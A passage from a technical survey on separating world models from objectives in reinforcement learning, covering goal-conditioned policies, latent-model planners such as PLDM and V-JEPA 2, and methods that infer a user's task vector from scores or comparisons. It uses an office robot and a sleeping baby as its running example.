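Suppose two people ask the office robot to go to the post room. The short route takes 6 steps, and the third and fourth of these pass through the nursery. The corridor takes 9 steps. The first person doesn't mind which way the robot goes. The second has a baby asleep in the nursery and would put a penalty of 0.5 on each step there. With γ = 0.9, the routes are worth:

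| | Through the nursery | Along the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Value the policy computes for either person | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Worth to the first person | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Worth to the second person | −0.16 | 0.39 |

The policy receives the same input for both requests, so it returns the same actions and the robot goes through the nursery both times. A better network would do this more reliably. If most of the recorded people had used the corridor, a method that stays close to the data might send the robot through the corridor for both requests. In either case, the discount factor and the records determine the route, and the second person cannot influence it.

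The developer could add a flag to the state that records whether the robot has entered the nursery on this trip. The second person could then ask for "post room, flag off". But the developer has to anticipate that someone will care about the nursery, and the flag rules the nursery out entirely, even though this person might accept it if the corridor were flooded. The first person, who doesn't care, also has to choose a setting.

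The trade-off between speed and everything else is also fixed. With γ = 0.9, a 70% chance of arriving in 6 steps is worth 0.372, and a 95% chance of arriving in 9 steps is worth 0.368, so the policy takes the riskier route for everyone. Someone sending a birthday cake or paying for the electricity would probably choose differently.

Objectives that cover a stretch of time have no end state. A person who wants a room kept between 19 and 21 degrees, or the robot's day split evenly between two offices, can't point to a state in which the job is finished. Even "be at the post room" could mean arriving there or staying there. OGBench ends an episode when the agent arrives, while Wang and colleagues count the steps that the agent spends near the target. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly includes time at the goal in its formulation and tests how much that time matters.

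Leaving everything else undisturbed is more complicated. In OGBench, a target is a complete state, including every joint angle and the position of every object. If the state includes a vase, a target with the vase intact rules out breaking it, but the agent may still move the vase and put it back. The user also has to fill in every detail, including ones that other people will have changed by the time the robot arrives, and a policy that matches the target exactly would undo their changes. In one OGBench variant, the target includes only what counts towards success, such as the robot's position. This is much easier to specify, but it no longer rules out breaking the vase.

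### Saying more than one state

One partial remedy is to let the user name a set of acceptable states, so the first person can accept the post room with the flag on or off. If the outcomes of actions are certain, an ordinary universal value function handles this without retraining, because the agent can compute the value of each state in the set and head for the one with the highest value.

World value functions extend this by learning values for many goals in a form that can be combined when the system is used. Frasco, Jarvis and Nangue Tasse (2026), in *Learning World Value Functions with Successor Representation and Vision Models*, describe the number of possible combinations as growing super-exponentially. For example, three yes-or-no properties divide end states into eight kinds, and a task may accept any selection of the eight, which makes 256 tasks. The drawback is that the agent normally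 has to learn the basic tasks by visiting every state that could matter for reward. Frasco and colleagues reduce this work by returning to Q = M r, with one shared table of visits for the environment and a separate reward map for each goal, which a vision model can fill in. In two-dimensional navigation, their method matched an ideal reference agent when the rewards changed, while conventional agents failed. However, combining end states doesn't constrain the route, so a robot told to end up anywhere but the nursery may still drive through it.

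Ordered sequences of goals constrain the route somewhat. "Reach the corridor, then the post room" would satisfy the second person in most buildings. Language is the natural way to give such instructions, and a policy can take a sentence as input instead of a state. But training it requires a rule for deciding whether a journey satisfied the sentence, which leaves the problem to whoever writes that rule. For safety, *Arrive and Survive* (2026) adds a one-bit failure signal to the target.

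HILP replaces the target with a direction. It learns a map φ from states to points in a space where distance stands for travel time, and then trains a policy for every direction z with the reward

r(s, s′) = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

which pays the agent for moving along z. When a user supplies a reward function, the system fits z by regression, as with successor features, so HILP accepts more kinds of input than a target state.

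But it helps the second person very little. Without discounting, the intermediate terms in the rewards along a journey cancel, so the total is (φ(end) − φ(start)) · z whichever way the robot went. With discounting, the route affects the total only through the timing of progress, so the best-fitting z can at most turn a dislike of the nursery into a general pull away from that part of the building. The map is also only approximate, because distances in such a space are the same in both directions and travel times often aren't.

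### Does a capable agent contain a world model?

These policies never predict the next state explicitly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good at enough goals must nevertheless have learned to. The environment in their theorem has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent sees the full state. The agent's choices involve no randomness. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and for every goal the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Then anyone who can watch what the agent does when given different goals can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

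√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.24 at n = 11 and 0.07 at n = 101.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a step north on a slippery floor succeeds 70% of the time. The agent must try that step 100 times, and its first action commits it to either at most k successes or more than k. A perfect agent picks "more than k" for every k up to 69 and "at most k" from 70 upwards. An observer can infer the probability from the switch at 70, without inspecting the agent's network.

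Richens and colleagues tested a version of this on a random environment with 20 states. Their agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals of every length, but the average error still fell as the agent became able to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. It also shows that a much smaller family of goals is enough.

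The theorem doesn't apply usefully to most of the policies in this section, because a single target state is a goal with one subgoal, and at n = 1 the bound places no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove that the transition probabilities can't be inferred from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. The bound can also be too loose for rare events. With P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the permitted error is almost five times the probability, which is worrying if the rare event is an accident.

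The agents that the result covers contain predictions about their environment. Once someone extracts these predictions, a planner can use them for an objective that the agent never trained on. The result also implies that developers can't produce an agent that is broadly competent at goals unless it learns how its environment behaves. A system can, however, learn to predict without pursuing any goal.

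But this falls short of the clean separation that decoupling aims for. The theorem shows that a policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the network keeps this information apart from what it has learned about pursuing goals, or even that it uses the information to plan, as Richens and colleagues stress. Such an agent has learned to predict and to pursue goals together. The success condition also doesn't make the agent neutral. If the goal is to reach the post room eventually and both routes always get there, an agent that goes through the nursery every time has a failure rate of zero.

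## Planning with an explicit world model

The second person in the post-room example had no way to tell a goal-conditioned policy about the baby in the nursery. A planner that predicts every step of a route can account for such a wish because it scores the whole route, not only the end. It needs an explicit one-step world model, which developers can train on recordings without rewards. Each user then supplies a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed.

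### Predict, score, act and plan again

Most recent systems compress each camera image into a latent state, a list of numbers that is easier to predict than the pixels. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, built a simple version called PLDM, for Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model. It has an encoder h and a predictor f:

ẑ₀ = h(s₀)

ẑₜ = f(ẑₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

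The hat marks a prediction. Training takes a recorded run, predicts all its latent states from the first image and the actions, and minimises

sum over t of ‖ẑₜ − h(sₜ)‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted latent states and the actual ones. There is no reward in this loss. It does have a useless solution, though: an encoder that turns every image into the same numbers makes prediction perfect. Sobal and colleagues therefore add terms that force the latent states to vary. They also train a small network to recover the action from two successive latent states, so the encoder has to keep track of what the agent controls.

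To use the model, a person supplies an image of a target state s_g. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

cost = ‖h(s_g) − ẑ₁‖ + ‖h(s_g) − ẑ₂‖ + … + ‖h(s_g) − ẑ_H‖

where H is the number of steps it looks ahead. It draws many random action sequences, runs each through f, and combines them with most weight on the cheapest. The agent carries out the first action and observes the real result, and the planner starts again from there. Engineers call this loop model-predictive control. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes the same division as a general design, in which a separate cost module evaluates the futures that the world model predicts.

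Only the cost changes between users, while h and f stay the same. Suppose both people who want the post room assign a cost of 1 to each step, and the second adds 5 for each step in the nursery. The short route takes 6 steps, 2 of them in the nursery, and the corridor takes 9. For the first person, the short route costs 6 and the corridor costs 9, so the robot goes through the nursery. For the second, the short route costs 16, so the robot takes the corridor. If the corridor floods, the robot goes through the nursery for the second person too, because it is the only route left. An absolute ban on the nursery would have left the robot with no route.

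A planner could also let each user decide how much risk to accept, but this requires a model that predicts how likely each outcome is. PLDM predicts a single future, and Sobal and colleagues tested it only in deterministic environments.

### Planning compared with learned policies

Sobal and colleagues compared PLDM with five methods that learn policies. Four are goal-conditioned: contrastive learning, implicit Q-learning, HIQL and plain imitation of recorded behaviour. The fifth is HILP, which learns to move in any direction on a map of travel times. The researchers made 23 datasets in two navigation environments, varying the amount of data, the length of the recordings and how purposefully the recorded agent moved.

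In the first environment, the agent is a dot in one of two rooms joined by a door, and it has to reach a point in the other room within 200 steps. All datasets in this table contain 3 million steps. In the last column, no recording passes through the door.

| Method | Good data | No recorded crossings |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 93.6% | 22.0% |
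| Contrastive | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| Imitation | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM | 79.6% | 34.4% |

With good data, the planner came last. Sobal and colleagues suspect that it gains less from recordings of skilful behaviour because it learns how the environment behaves but not how to act in it. When the data contained no recorded crossings, it came second, far behind HILP. Its lead over HIQL is uncertain because HIQL's results varied by about 14 points across three training runs.

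PLDM did better when data were scarce or poor. With a few thousand recorded steps, it still succeeded almost half the time, more than any other method. When each recording lasted 16 steps and the longest journeys took about 90, the goal-conditioned methods failed, but HILP and PLDM could still combine the short recordings into longer routes. These two also did best on recordings of an agent moving at random. Random movement is a poor example to imitate, but it shows the effects of each action as well as purposeful movement does.

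In the second environment, Sobal and colleagues trained the methods on 5, 10, 20 or 40 maze layouts and tested them on others. Every method had succeeded at least 97% of the time in a single fixed maze, but only PLDM worked reliably in new ones, even after training on five layouts. The input includes a picture of the maze from above, and a rule such as "walls stop movement" holds in any layout, whereas a policy for getting around one maze may be useless in the next. Part of PLDM's advantage may also come from its architecture, because its predictor was a small convolutional network, which applies the same calculation everywhere in the picture.

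To test a new objective, the researchers reversed the sign of the cost, so that the agent had to avoid a pursuer that always took the shortest path towards it. With no further training, the PLDM planner took the pursuer's position as its target and maximised the distance from it. For HILP, the researchers reversed the direction of travel. PLDM escaped more successfully than HILP and kept a greater distance from the pursuer. The goal-conditioned methods could not be tested because their only input is a state to reach.

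This shows transfer to an objective that training never included, but the transfer is modest because the new cost uses the same distance as the old one. The study does not test conflicting objectives, and it leaves out forward-backward models, which accept any reward function.

Planning also took about 100 times as long as running a policy. A 200-step episode took 13.44 seconds with PLDM and 0.12 seconds with implicit Q-learning. Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that both environments are very simple. Neither requires grasping, pushing or balancing.

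### How small errors grow

A planner feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one, so errors build up. Suppose each prediction of a robot's position adds an error of 1 centimetre and enlarges the existing error by 10%, because the model is predicting from a slightly wrong position. The total error is about 6 centimetres after 5 steps, 16 after 10 and 57 after 20, by which point the robot may be on the wrong side of a door frame.

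Replanning helps because every new observation resets the error. But each plan must still be long enough to show whether a route reaches the goal, and the number of plans to search grows with length even faster than the errors do. With four possible moves per step, there are about a million plans of 10 steps and a trillion of 20.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reduces both problems by adding a second model that predicts several steps at once, using compressed summaries of action sequences. A high-level planner uses this model to find a rough route, and the first predicted state on that route becomes the target for an ordinary step-by-step planner. The paper tests the idea on larger versions of the mazes, again with layouts not in the training data. The columns give the distance to the target in cells.

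| Method | 5–8 | 9–12 | 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HILP | 48% | 20% | 10% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 85% | 40% | 33% |
| HIQL | 88% | 73% | 48% |
| PLDM | 100% | 84% | 44% |
| PLDM with two levels | 100% | 95% | 83% |

Over the longest distances, ordinary PLDM did slightly worse than HIQL, which never predicts the next state. So the planner's advantage in unfamiliar mazes holds only over distances it can plan accurately. Adding a second level of planning restores that advantage, and the two-level planner needs less computation to reach the same success rate.

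Another remedy is to train the model on its own predictions. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) found that when robot models were trained to predict only two steps ahead, larger models were often no better than smaller ones at reaching around an obstacle. After a final stage of training with ten-step predictions, results improved steadily with the amount of computation.

### Searching for the model's mistakes

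A planner tends to choose plans that its model overrates, just as an agent with a fixed dataset tends to choose actions whose value it overestimates. Suppose one sound plan ends 8 metres from the target and the model predicts this correctly. All other plans end 10 metres away, but the model's predictions for them are normally distributed around 10 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the planner compares the sound plan with 10 of the others, the best-looking of those appears to end about 8.5 metres away, so the planner usually makes the right choice. If it compares the sound plan with 1,000 others, the best-looking one appears to end about 6.8 metres away, so the extra searching leads the planner almost certainly to pick a worse plan.

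Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, compared a planner's predictions with actual results in a maze with a simulated four-legged robot. The planner starts from random actions and adjusts them step by step to reduce the predicted distance to a subgoal. At 720 moments, they stopped it after different numbers of adjustments and carried out its plan in the simulator. The first 10 adjustments reduced the actual error, measured in the model's latent space, from 25.3 to 23.0, but after 90 it was 23.4. The predicted error kept falling throughout, and the gap between prediction and reality grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

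The model could still distinguish good plans from bad ones when the plans came from recorded actions instead of long searches. Liu and colleagues gave it sets of eight plans and ran every plan from exactly the same simulator state. When the plans came from long searches, the model picked the best one 12% of the time, which is no better than chance. When they were recorded actions from similar situations, it picked the best one 27% of the time. In their system, a network trained on the recordings therefore proposes plans that might lead to the target, and the world model only chooses among them or makes small corrections. Choosing from 100 proposals reduced the actual error to 20.2.

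Using a proposal network removes some of the independence that made planning attractive. The network has learned from what the recorded agents did and takes a target as input, so a user with a different kind of cost function would need another source of proposals.

Search also makes it unpredictable whether a request will succeed. In the same maze, Liu and colleagues ran the original planner three times on 50 tasks, changing only its random starting actions. It solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the tasks, and 92% in at least one run. On almost half of the tasks, it succeeded in one run and failed in another.

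### What the latent state leaves out

A cost computed from the latent state can depend only on the information the encoder keeps. If the encoder h maps two states to the same latent state (h(s₁) = h(s₂)), every such cost gives them the same score, even if the user prefers one to the other.

Training with a task reward makes such losses likely. Suppose a developer trains the office robot's model only to predict the reward for deliveries. Whether the baby is asleep doesn't affect the mail, so recording it would use some of the network's limited capacity without improving its predictions. The encoder ends up giving the same numbers to states with the baby asleep and awake. If a parent later asks the robot to stay out during naps, no choice of cost can produce that behavior, and the developer has to retrain the encoder. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with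 Neurosymbolic World Models*, say that current world models generally have this problem because their latent states are tied to the training task.

The reward module in the system that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018 can be trained in two ways. It can learn on top of a frozen encoder, which preserves what the encoder has learned. It can also train alongside the dynamics module while choosing the actions that produce the data. The researchers expect the second arrangement to give a more compact representation focused on the target task, which helps the user who set that task but may harm later users with different objectives.

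How much a reward distorts the model depends on what else the model has to predict. *Dreamer*, a family of agents, learns to reconstruct its observations as well as to predict rewards. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced the third version, blocked each of these training signals in turn from shaping the latent state and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Developers can also leave the reward out, as *LaLa-World* (2026) does when it retrains the world models of Dreamer and two other agents as baselines for its own planner.

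A world model trained without rewards may still omit information a user needs. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) identifies encoders that pass the usual test for collapse, because they assign different numbers to different images, but still omit physical quantities needed for planning. Training the encoder to predict those quantities improved planning, particularly when data were limited. Someone must then choose the quantities, much as developers of successor features must choose the features. Tamassia and colleagues deliberately accept a similar limit. Their model predicts reward only from a set of symbols, and users can write any new reward over those symbols without collecting more experience.

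Even when latent states contain the relevant information, the distance between them may be a poor measure of what a person wants. A target image of a letter on a tray also shows the lighting, the furniture and the robot's own arm. The encoder, not the user, determines how much each of these adds to the distance. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, make this point about tasks that involve moving an object, where success depends on the object's position and angle relative to the goal. Success rates in both manipulation and navigation rose when they reshaped the latent space to reflect this.

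A cost function can use just part of the information in the latent state. Liu and colleagues trained a linear formula that recovered the robot's position in the maze from their model's latent state with almost perfect accuracy. A nursery penalty could use a similar formula, provided someone labels enough examples to fit it.

### Large models for robots and games

The largest tests of reward-free planning use robot arms. For *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze it and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The recordings included failures and carried no rewards or task labels. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, controlled arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. Given one target image, it always moved the arm to the right place, but it grasped a cup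 only 65% of the time and a box 25%.

Picking an object up and putting it down elsewhere is harder because the arm may first have to move away from the final position, and a planner that tries to get closer at every step won't make that move. Assran and colleagues solved this by supplying two intermediate images, so a person had already worked out the main stages of the task, though later experiments did without this help.

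| System | What the user supplies | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Three images | 80% | 65% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Final image only | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC with two-level planning | Final image only | 70% | 60% |
| π0.5, a policy that follows instructions | A sentence | 68% | 36% |

The first row comes from Assran and colleagues and the others from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, so the set-ups differ somewhat. Still, the drop from 80% to 0% shows how much the original success depended on the intermediate images.

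RoboJEPA, by Zholus and colleagues, is a much larger successor with 8 billion parameters, also trained without rewards, on 23 datasets covering 12 kinds of robot. Given a single image of the final state, it grasped objects 67% of the time, lifted them 50% of the time and completed pick-and-place 27% of the time. The instruction-following model π0.5 completed pick-and-place 53% of the time, but it grasped objects only 5% of the time and never lifted one. Zholus and colleagues suspect that this is because the robot dataset it was tuned on contains few instructions to lift. If they are right, π0.5's success depends more than RoboJEPA's on how often people asked for a task in the recordings. The comparison is only suggestive, because π0.5 was given a sentence and RoboJEPA an image.

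How a model represents a scene can matter as much as its size. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises its predictions around separate objects. On robot-arm tasks with visual targets, it succeeded 86.1% of the time, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. On placing objects, the success rates were 76.7% and 0%.

These planners are slow. V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds to choose each action, so a pick-and-place attempt of 18 actions took almost five minutes of computation. The model was also sensitive to the camera's position, and Assran and colleagues tried several positions before finding one that worked. More importantly for individual users, the robot planners received their objectives as target images. The experiments measured transfer to new places, objects and end states, but not to a cost function such as the nursery penalty.

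*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent for the video game Minecraft that separates prediction from reward only in the first stage of training. In that stage, its world model learns without rewards from 2,541 hours of people playing. Most of its knowledge can come from video alone, since it learned most of what actions do from only 100 hours with recorded keyboard and mouse actions. The developers then add rewards for 20 tasks and train the shared network further to predict both these rewards and the players' actions. Finally, they train a policy using the model's predictions instead of the game. The policy runs faster than a planner but needs training for each objective.

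Hafner and colleagues took two precautions that would help any shared model. The network's predictions of the future can't draw on the task input, so the requested task can't directly change the forecast. They also trained the predictions on a uniform sample of the recordings, because training on those where players succeeded would have made the forecasts too optimistic. In 1,000 hour-long games, the agent made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. It was the first agent to find a diamond without practising in the game. It worked through a fixed sequence of tasks it had trained on, so the result demonstrates skill but doesn't show transfer to a new objective.

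In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested new reward functions more directly. Using the third version of Dreamer and two variants, they let agents explore with 24 kinds of built-in motivation, such as curiosity. They then trained a policy for each task inside the resulting world model. The task reward never altered the model, and the agent gathered no new experience for the task. They call this zero-shot, although the policy networks need training. On 25 simulated control tasks in which the agent received readings from the body's joints, many of the 24 methods matched an agent that had trained with the task's reward throughout. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting played from images, the best method reached 51% of that agent's score.

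Reconstructing the images generally worked better there than predicting compressed states, perhaps because a model that has to reconstruct the whole image keeps details that no task has needed yet. V-JEPA 2 is instead designed to ignore details it can't predict, such as the position of each blade of grass. This makes prediction easier, but someone who cares about one of those details can't include it in their objective.

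## Turning a person's wishes into a reward the model can use

Even when a model keeps every detail a person cares about, the person still has to state an objective in a form the system can use. Successor-feature and forward-backward models take a task vector z, a list of 50 or more numbers that nobody could write by hand. People can instead state the objective in a more natural form, from which the system computes z.

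### Five kinds of input

| What the person supplies | How the system gets z |
|---|---|
| A reward function, written as a formula or program | Score a sample of stored states with it, then fit z to the scores |
| Scores for sample states | Fit z to the scores |
| Choices between pairs of recordings | Find the z that gives the chosen recordings higher scores |
| A demonstration | Average B(s), the features of state s, over the demonstration |
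| A sentence | Have another model turn it into one of the inputs above |

The first two rows use the same fit, usually least squares, and differ only in who does the scoring. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) follows the standard practice of using 50,000 scored states. Scoring them takes almost no effort if the reward is a line of code in a simulator, but a person who spent ten seconds on each state would need 139 hours. Writing a reward function avoids that labour, provided a program can recognise what the person cares about. It is hard, for example, to compute from a camera image whether a baby is asleep, even though the goal is easy to state.

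### When the fit reverses a person's wishes

Least squares finds the z that makes the fitted rewards φ(s) · z as close as possible to the person's scores. When no linear combination of the features equals the reward, the remaining error is smallest where there are the most samples.

Suppose a model has a single feature, which is 1 in the garden and −1 in the workshop. The sample contains eight garden states and two workshop states. A user scores the garden 0.5 and the workshop 1. The best-fitting weight is

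z = (8 × 1 × 0.5 + 2 × (−1) × 1) / 10 = 0.2

so the fitted reward is 0.2 in the garden and −0.2 in the workshop, and the user's favourite place ranks last. With two garden states and eight workshop states, the weight is −0.7 and the order is right. The user wants the same thing both times.

Someone with the opposite taste, who scores the garden 1 and the workshop 0.5, gets a weight of 0.7 from the first sample, and the agent correctly goes to the garden. Whether the system infers a given person's wishes correctly therefore depends on the frequencies in the dataset. This effect arises before the agent acts, so it is in addition to any penalty for departing from recorded behaviour.

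The result also depends on where the user sets zero. If the first user had expressed the same wishes as −0.5 and 0, the weight would have been −0.4, which gives the right order. In an example this small, a developer could fix this by subtracting the average score or adding a constant feature, but neither remedy guarantees the right order with dozens of learned features and thousands of kinds of state.

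### Fitting the order as well as the scores

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, explain when such errors matter. Suppose the agent follows the best policy for the fitted reward. They prove that

loss ≤ (difference in visits) × (largest error in the fitted reward)

The first factor sums, over all states, the differences between the agent's discounted visits and those of the policy that is truly best for the user. The loss is therefore zero if either the reward or the behaviour is right.

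In the example, suppose the agent chooses one place and stays there, with γ = 0.9. The largest reward error is 1.2 for both samples, because each fit is off by that much in the place with less data. But with the first sample the agent makes its 10 visits to the wrong place and loses 5, while with the second it loses nothing. The bound is loose, since it allows a loss of 24 in the first case, but it shows why making the average reward error small is not enough.

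Nobody knows the best policy's visits in advance, so Tu and colleagues use a substitute. Their method, BLS (for "beyond least squares"), divides the sampled states into a high-reward group and a low-reward group, then adjusts z to minimise

log Σ exp(−φ(s) · z) over the high group + log Σ exp(φ(s) · z) over the low group + λ × average of (φ(s) · z − φ(s) · z₀)²

where z₀ is the least-squares answer. The first two terms form the margin loss. They raise the lowest fitted rewards in the high group and reduce the highest ones in the low group. The last term keeps the fitted rewards close to those from least squares, and λ sets its strength.

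For the first user, the margin loss is 2z plus a constant, and the sample counts, 2 and 8, affect only the constant. If we leave out some rescaling in the full method, the minimum is at z = 0.2 − 1/λ, so the order is right whenever λ is below 5.

Tu and colleagues tested BLS on OGBench, the goal-reaching benchmark, using models with five kinds of features. They kept the networks fixed and changed only z. The table gives average success rates, as percentages, over nine sets of tasks.

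| Features | State readings: least squares | State readings: BLS | Images: least squares | Images: BLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| ICVF | 25.8 | 28.3 | 23.2 | 23.3 |
| HILP | 31.1 | 39.1 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| Forward-backward | 40.8 | 44.8 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6 | 45.3 | 35.7 | 39.8 |

Every average rose, but results on some tasks got worse. In the large maze with short recordings, the forward-backward model's score fell from 51.5% to 45.7%. On DMC, a set of simulated control tasks with more finely graded rewards, BLS improved results on 18 of 20 tasks and raised the average return from 563 to 619. On HumEnv, which tests a simulated humanoid, it improved results on 42 of 45 tasks. Across five separately trained humanoid models, the average rose from 50% of an expert's score to 65%. The adjustment took less than 1.5 seconds.

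Weighted regression, a simpler correction, achieves much of the gain on the humanoid tasks. It multiplies each state's contribution by exp(10 × reward), so a state with reward 1 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with reward 0. Weighted regression reached 61%, and BLS starting from its answer reached 70%. Least squares therefore seems to struggle on these tasks mostly because it gives too little weight to the rare states that people value most.

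More features didn't help least squares either. In one maze, Tu and colleagues trained models with 25 to 1,000 features and fitted z to the same number of samples each time. Least squares succeeded 74% of the time with 50 features and 9% with 500, while BLS stayed at 80% or above. A developer who adds features to represent more people's wishes could therefore infer those wishes less accurately.

How a request is expressed can matter even more than the fitting method. For 50 target poses on HumEnv, least squares fitted to a closeness score reached the pose 14% of the time. Using B of the target state as the task vector reached it 50% of the time, and BLS raised this to 52%.

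BLS helps people who want to reach a few rare states more than people who want to avoid a few. If a parent scores the nursery −10 and every corridor 0, the nursery and the corridors all fall into the low group, and the margin loss treats them alike. Only the λ term reflects how much worse the nursery is. The best λ also depends on how rare high rewards are, and Tu and colleagues set it separately for each kind of feature on OGBench, from 0.3 to 20.

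Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, deal with the frequencies directly. Their method, ZOL, weights each recorded state by how much more often a candidate policy would visit it than the data do. A forward-backward model already contains this ratio:

ratio(s) ≈ (1 − γ) × (average of F over starting states) · B(s)

The system then searches recorded states alone to find the z with the highest weighted reward. In Tu and colleagues' tests, ZOL averaged 40.2% on OGBench, slightly below the 40.8% for least squares. But on the tasks with a drawer, a window and a cube, ZOL succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 8% for least squares and 10% for BLS.

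### Asking for scores while acting

Scoring 50,000 states in advance wastes most of a person's effort, because many of the states are alike. Rupf and colleagues' system, OpTI-BFM, starts with no idea of the objective and learns it from the scores it receives as it acts. It keeps a running least-squares estimate ẑ and a table V that records which features it has already seen scored. At each step it follows the policy for the z that maximises

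ψ(s, z) · ẑ + β × √( ψ(s, z) · V⁻¹ψ(s, z) )

where ψ is the policy's successor features. The first term is the value that the policy seems to have. The second is large when the policy leads to features with few scores, so the agent gives unfamiliar outcomes the benefit of the doubt.

On 12 simulated control tasks, the system matched the policy based on 50,000 scores within five episodes, or 5,000 steps. Each step still needed a score, which at ten seconds each is 14 hours of someone's time. In a variant, the agent asks for a score only when

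log(1 + φ(s) · V⁻¹φ(s))

exceeds a threshold. Take the office robot, whose two features count coffees and letters, and let V start as the identity matrix. After nine scored coffee deliveries, a tenth would give 0.10 on this measure and a first letter 0.69, so the robot asks about the letter. In the easier tasks, this reduced the number of scores by more than a factor of ten with no loss in performance. A person could then finish in an hour or so.

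Rupf and colleagues prove that, for a version that updates z once per episode, the total loss over n episodes grows roughly as d√n, where d is the number of features, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes accurate successor features and a reward within the feature span. If part of the reward lies outside the span, the bound gains a term proportional to n, so the bound on the average loss no longer shrinks towards zero, however much more scoring is done.

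Wishes can also change. When the researchers gradually changed a simulated walker's target speed, the standard version adapted poorly because thousands of old scores outweighed the new ones. Giving older scores less weight solved this, but reducing their weight too quickly left the estimate so uncertain that the agent could settle on poor behaviour.

Giving unscored states the benefit of the doubt is a problem when mistakes can do harm. In a maze, the agent explored everywhere before settling on the target. An office robot following the same rule would enter the nursery to learn how the parent scores it. Some initial scores would help. Rupf and colleagues found that a few scored states from the training data quickly improved the agent's performance in the first episodes.

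Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, start from the least-squares vector and improve it through practice. They trace poor vectors to features that discard part of the reward, and to data with few examples of the states that earn it. Their first method, ReLA, splits the value of an action in two:

Q(s, a) = value from the fitted reward + value from the part that the fit missed

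The pretrained model supplies the first part. A small new network learns the second from practice, and the system adjusts z to increase the sum. The other method, LoLA, samples vectors near the current one and runs each for a fixed number of steps. It adds the model's estimate of later reward to the reward collected, then moves towards the vectors that scored best. To compare vectors fairly, LoLA has to restart from the same state many times, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible in a real setting such as a kitchen.

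Over 64 tasks and four pretrained models, the gains were 10–40% within a few tens of episodes, so the models already contained better policies than least squares had found. But when Tu and colleagues gave each method 20 practice episodes on OGBench, ReLA averaged 20.8% and LoLA 27.7%, while plain least squares averaged 28.7%. OGBench rewards an agent only for reaching the target, so an agent that never reaches it learns little from practice, which may explain the difference.

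### Choosing between recordings

Many people find it easier to say which of two clips they prefer than to score either one. The usual model of such choices, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that a person picks clip 1 over clip 2 with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R is a clip's total reward, up to a scaling factor. Most systems fit a reward function to the choices and then train a policy on it.

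Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, leave out the reward function. They average B over each clip and look for the z that minimises

−log [ exp(z · B(chosen)) / (exp(z · B(chosen)) + exp(z · B(rejected))) ]

This is the Bradley–Terry formula if the reward is a weighted sum of the features in B and those features are uncorrelated and of equal size. The loss is convex in z when the networks are frozen, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

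Comparisons also avoid the problem in the garden example. The first user always chooses a workshop clip over a garden clip, and each of these choices pushes z below zero, regardless of how many garden states the data contain or where the user puts the zero of their scale.

Yang and colleagues tested their method with 2,000 comparisons per task. The table gives average returns out of 1,000 on three of their four simulated bodies. The last column shows results for a forward-backward model whose z came from 10,000 steps scored with the true reward.

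| Body | Best earlier comparison method | Search for z only | Search and fine-tuning | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 254 | 533 | 763 | 720 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 663 | 847 | 562 |
| Point moving in a plane | 338 | 69 | 571 | 399 |

Fine-tuning gives the best results, but it changes F and B to suit one objective, so every user would need a separate copy of the networks. For a shared model, the relevant column is the search for z alone. This search clearly beat the earlier methods on the walker and narrowly beat them on the four-legged robot, but it failed with the moving point, whose dataset has little data from some regions.

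Fitting a reward function first did worse. The fitted rewards clustered in the middle of the range, and fine-tuning with such a reward on the four-legged robot scored 714 instead of 847. The fine-tuned method lost only about 10% when it used 200 comparisons instead of 2,000. At ten seconds per comparison, 200 take about half an hour and 2,000 take about five and a half hours.

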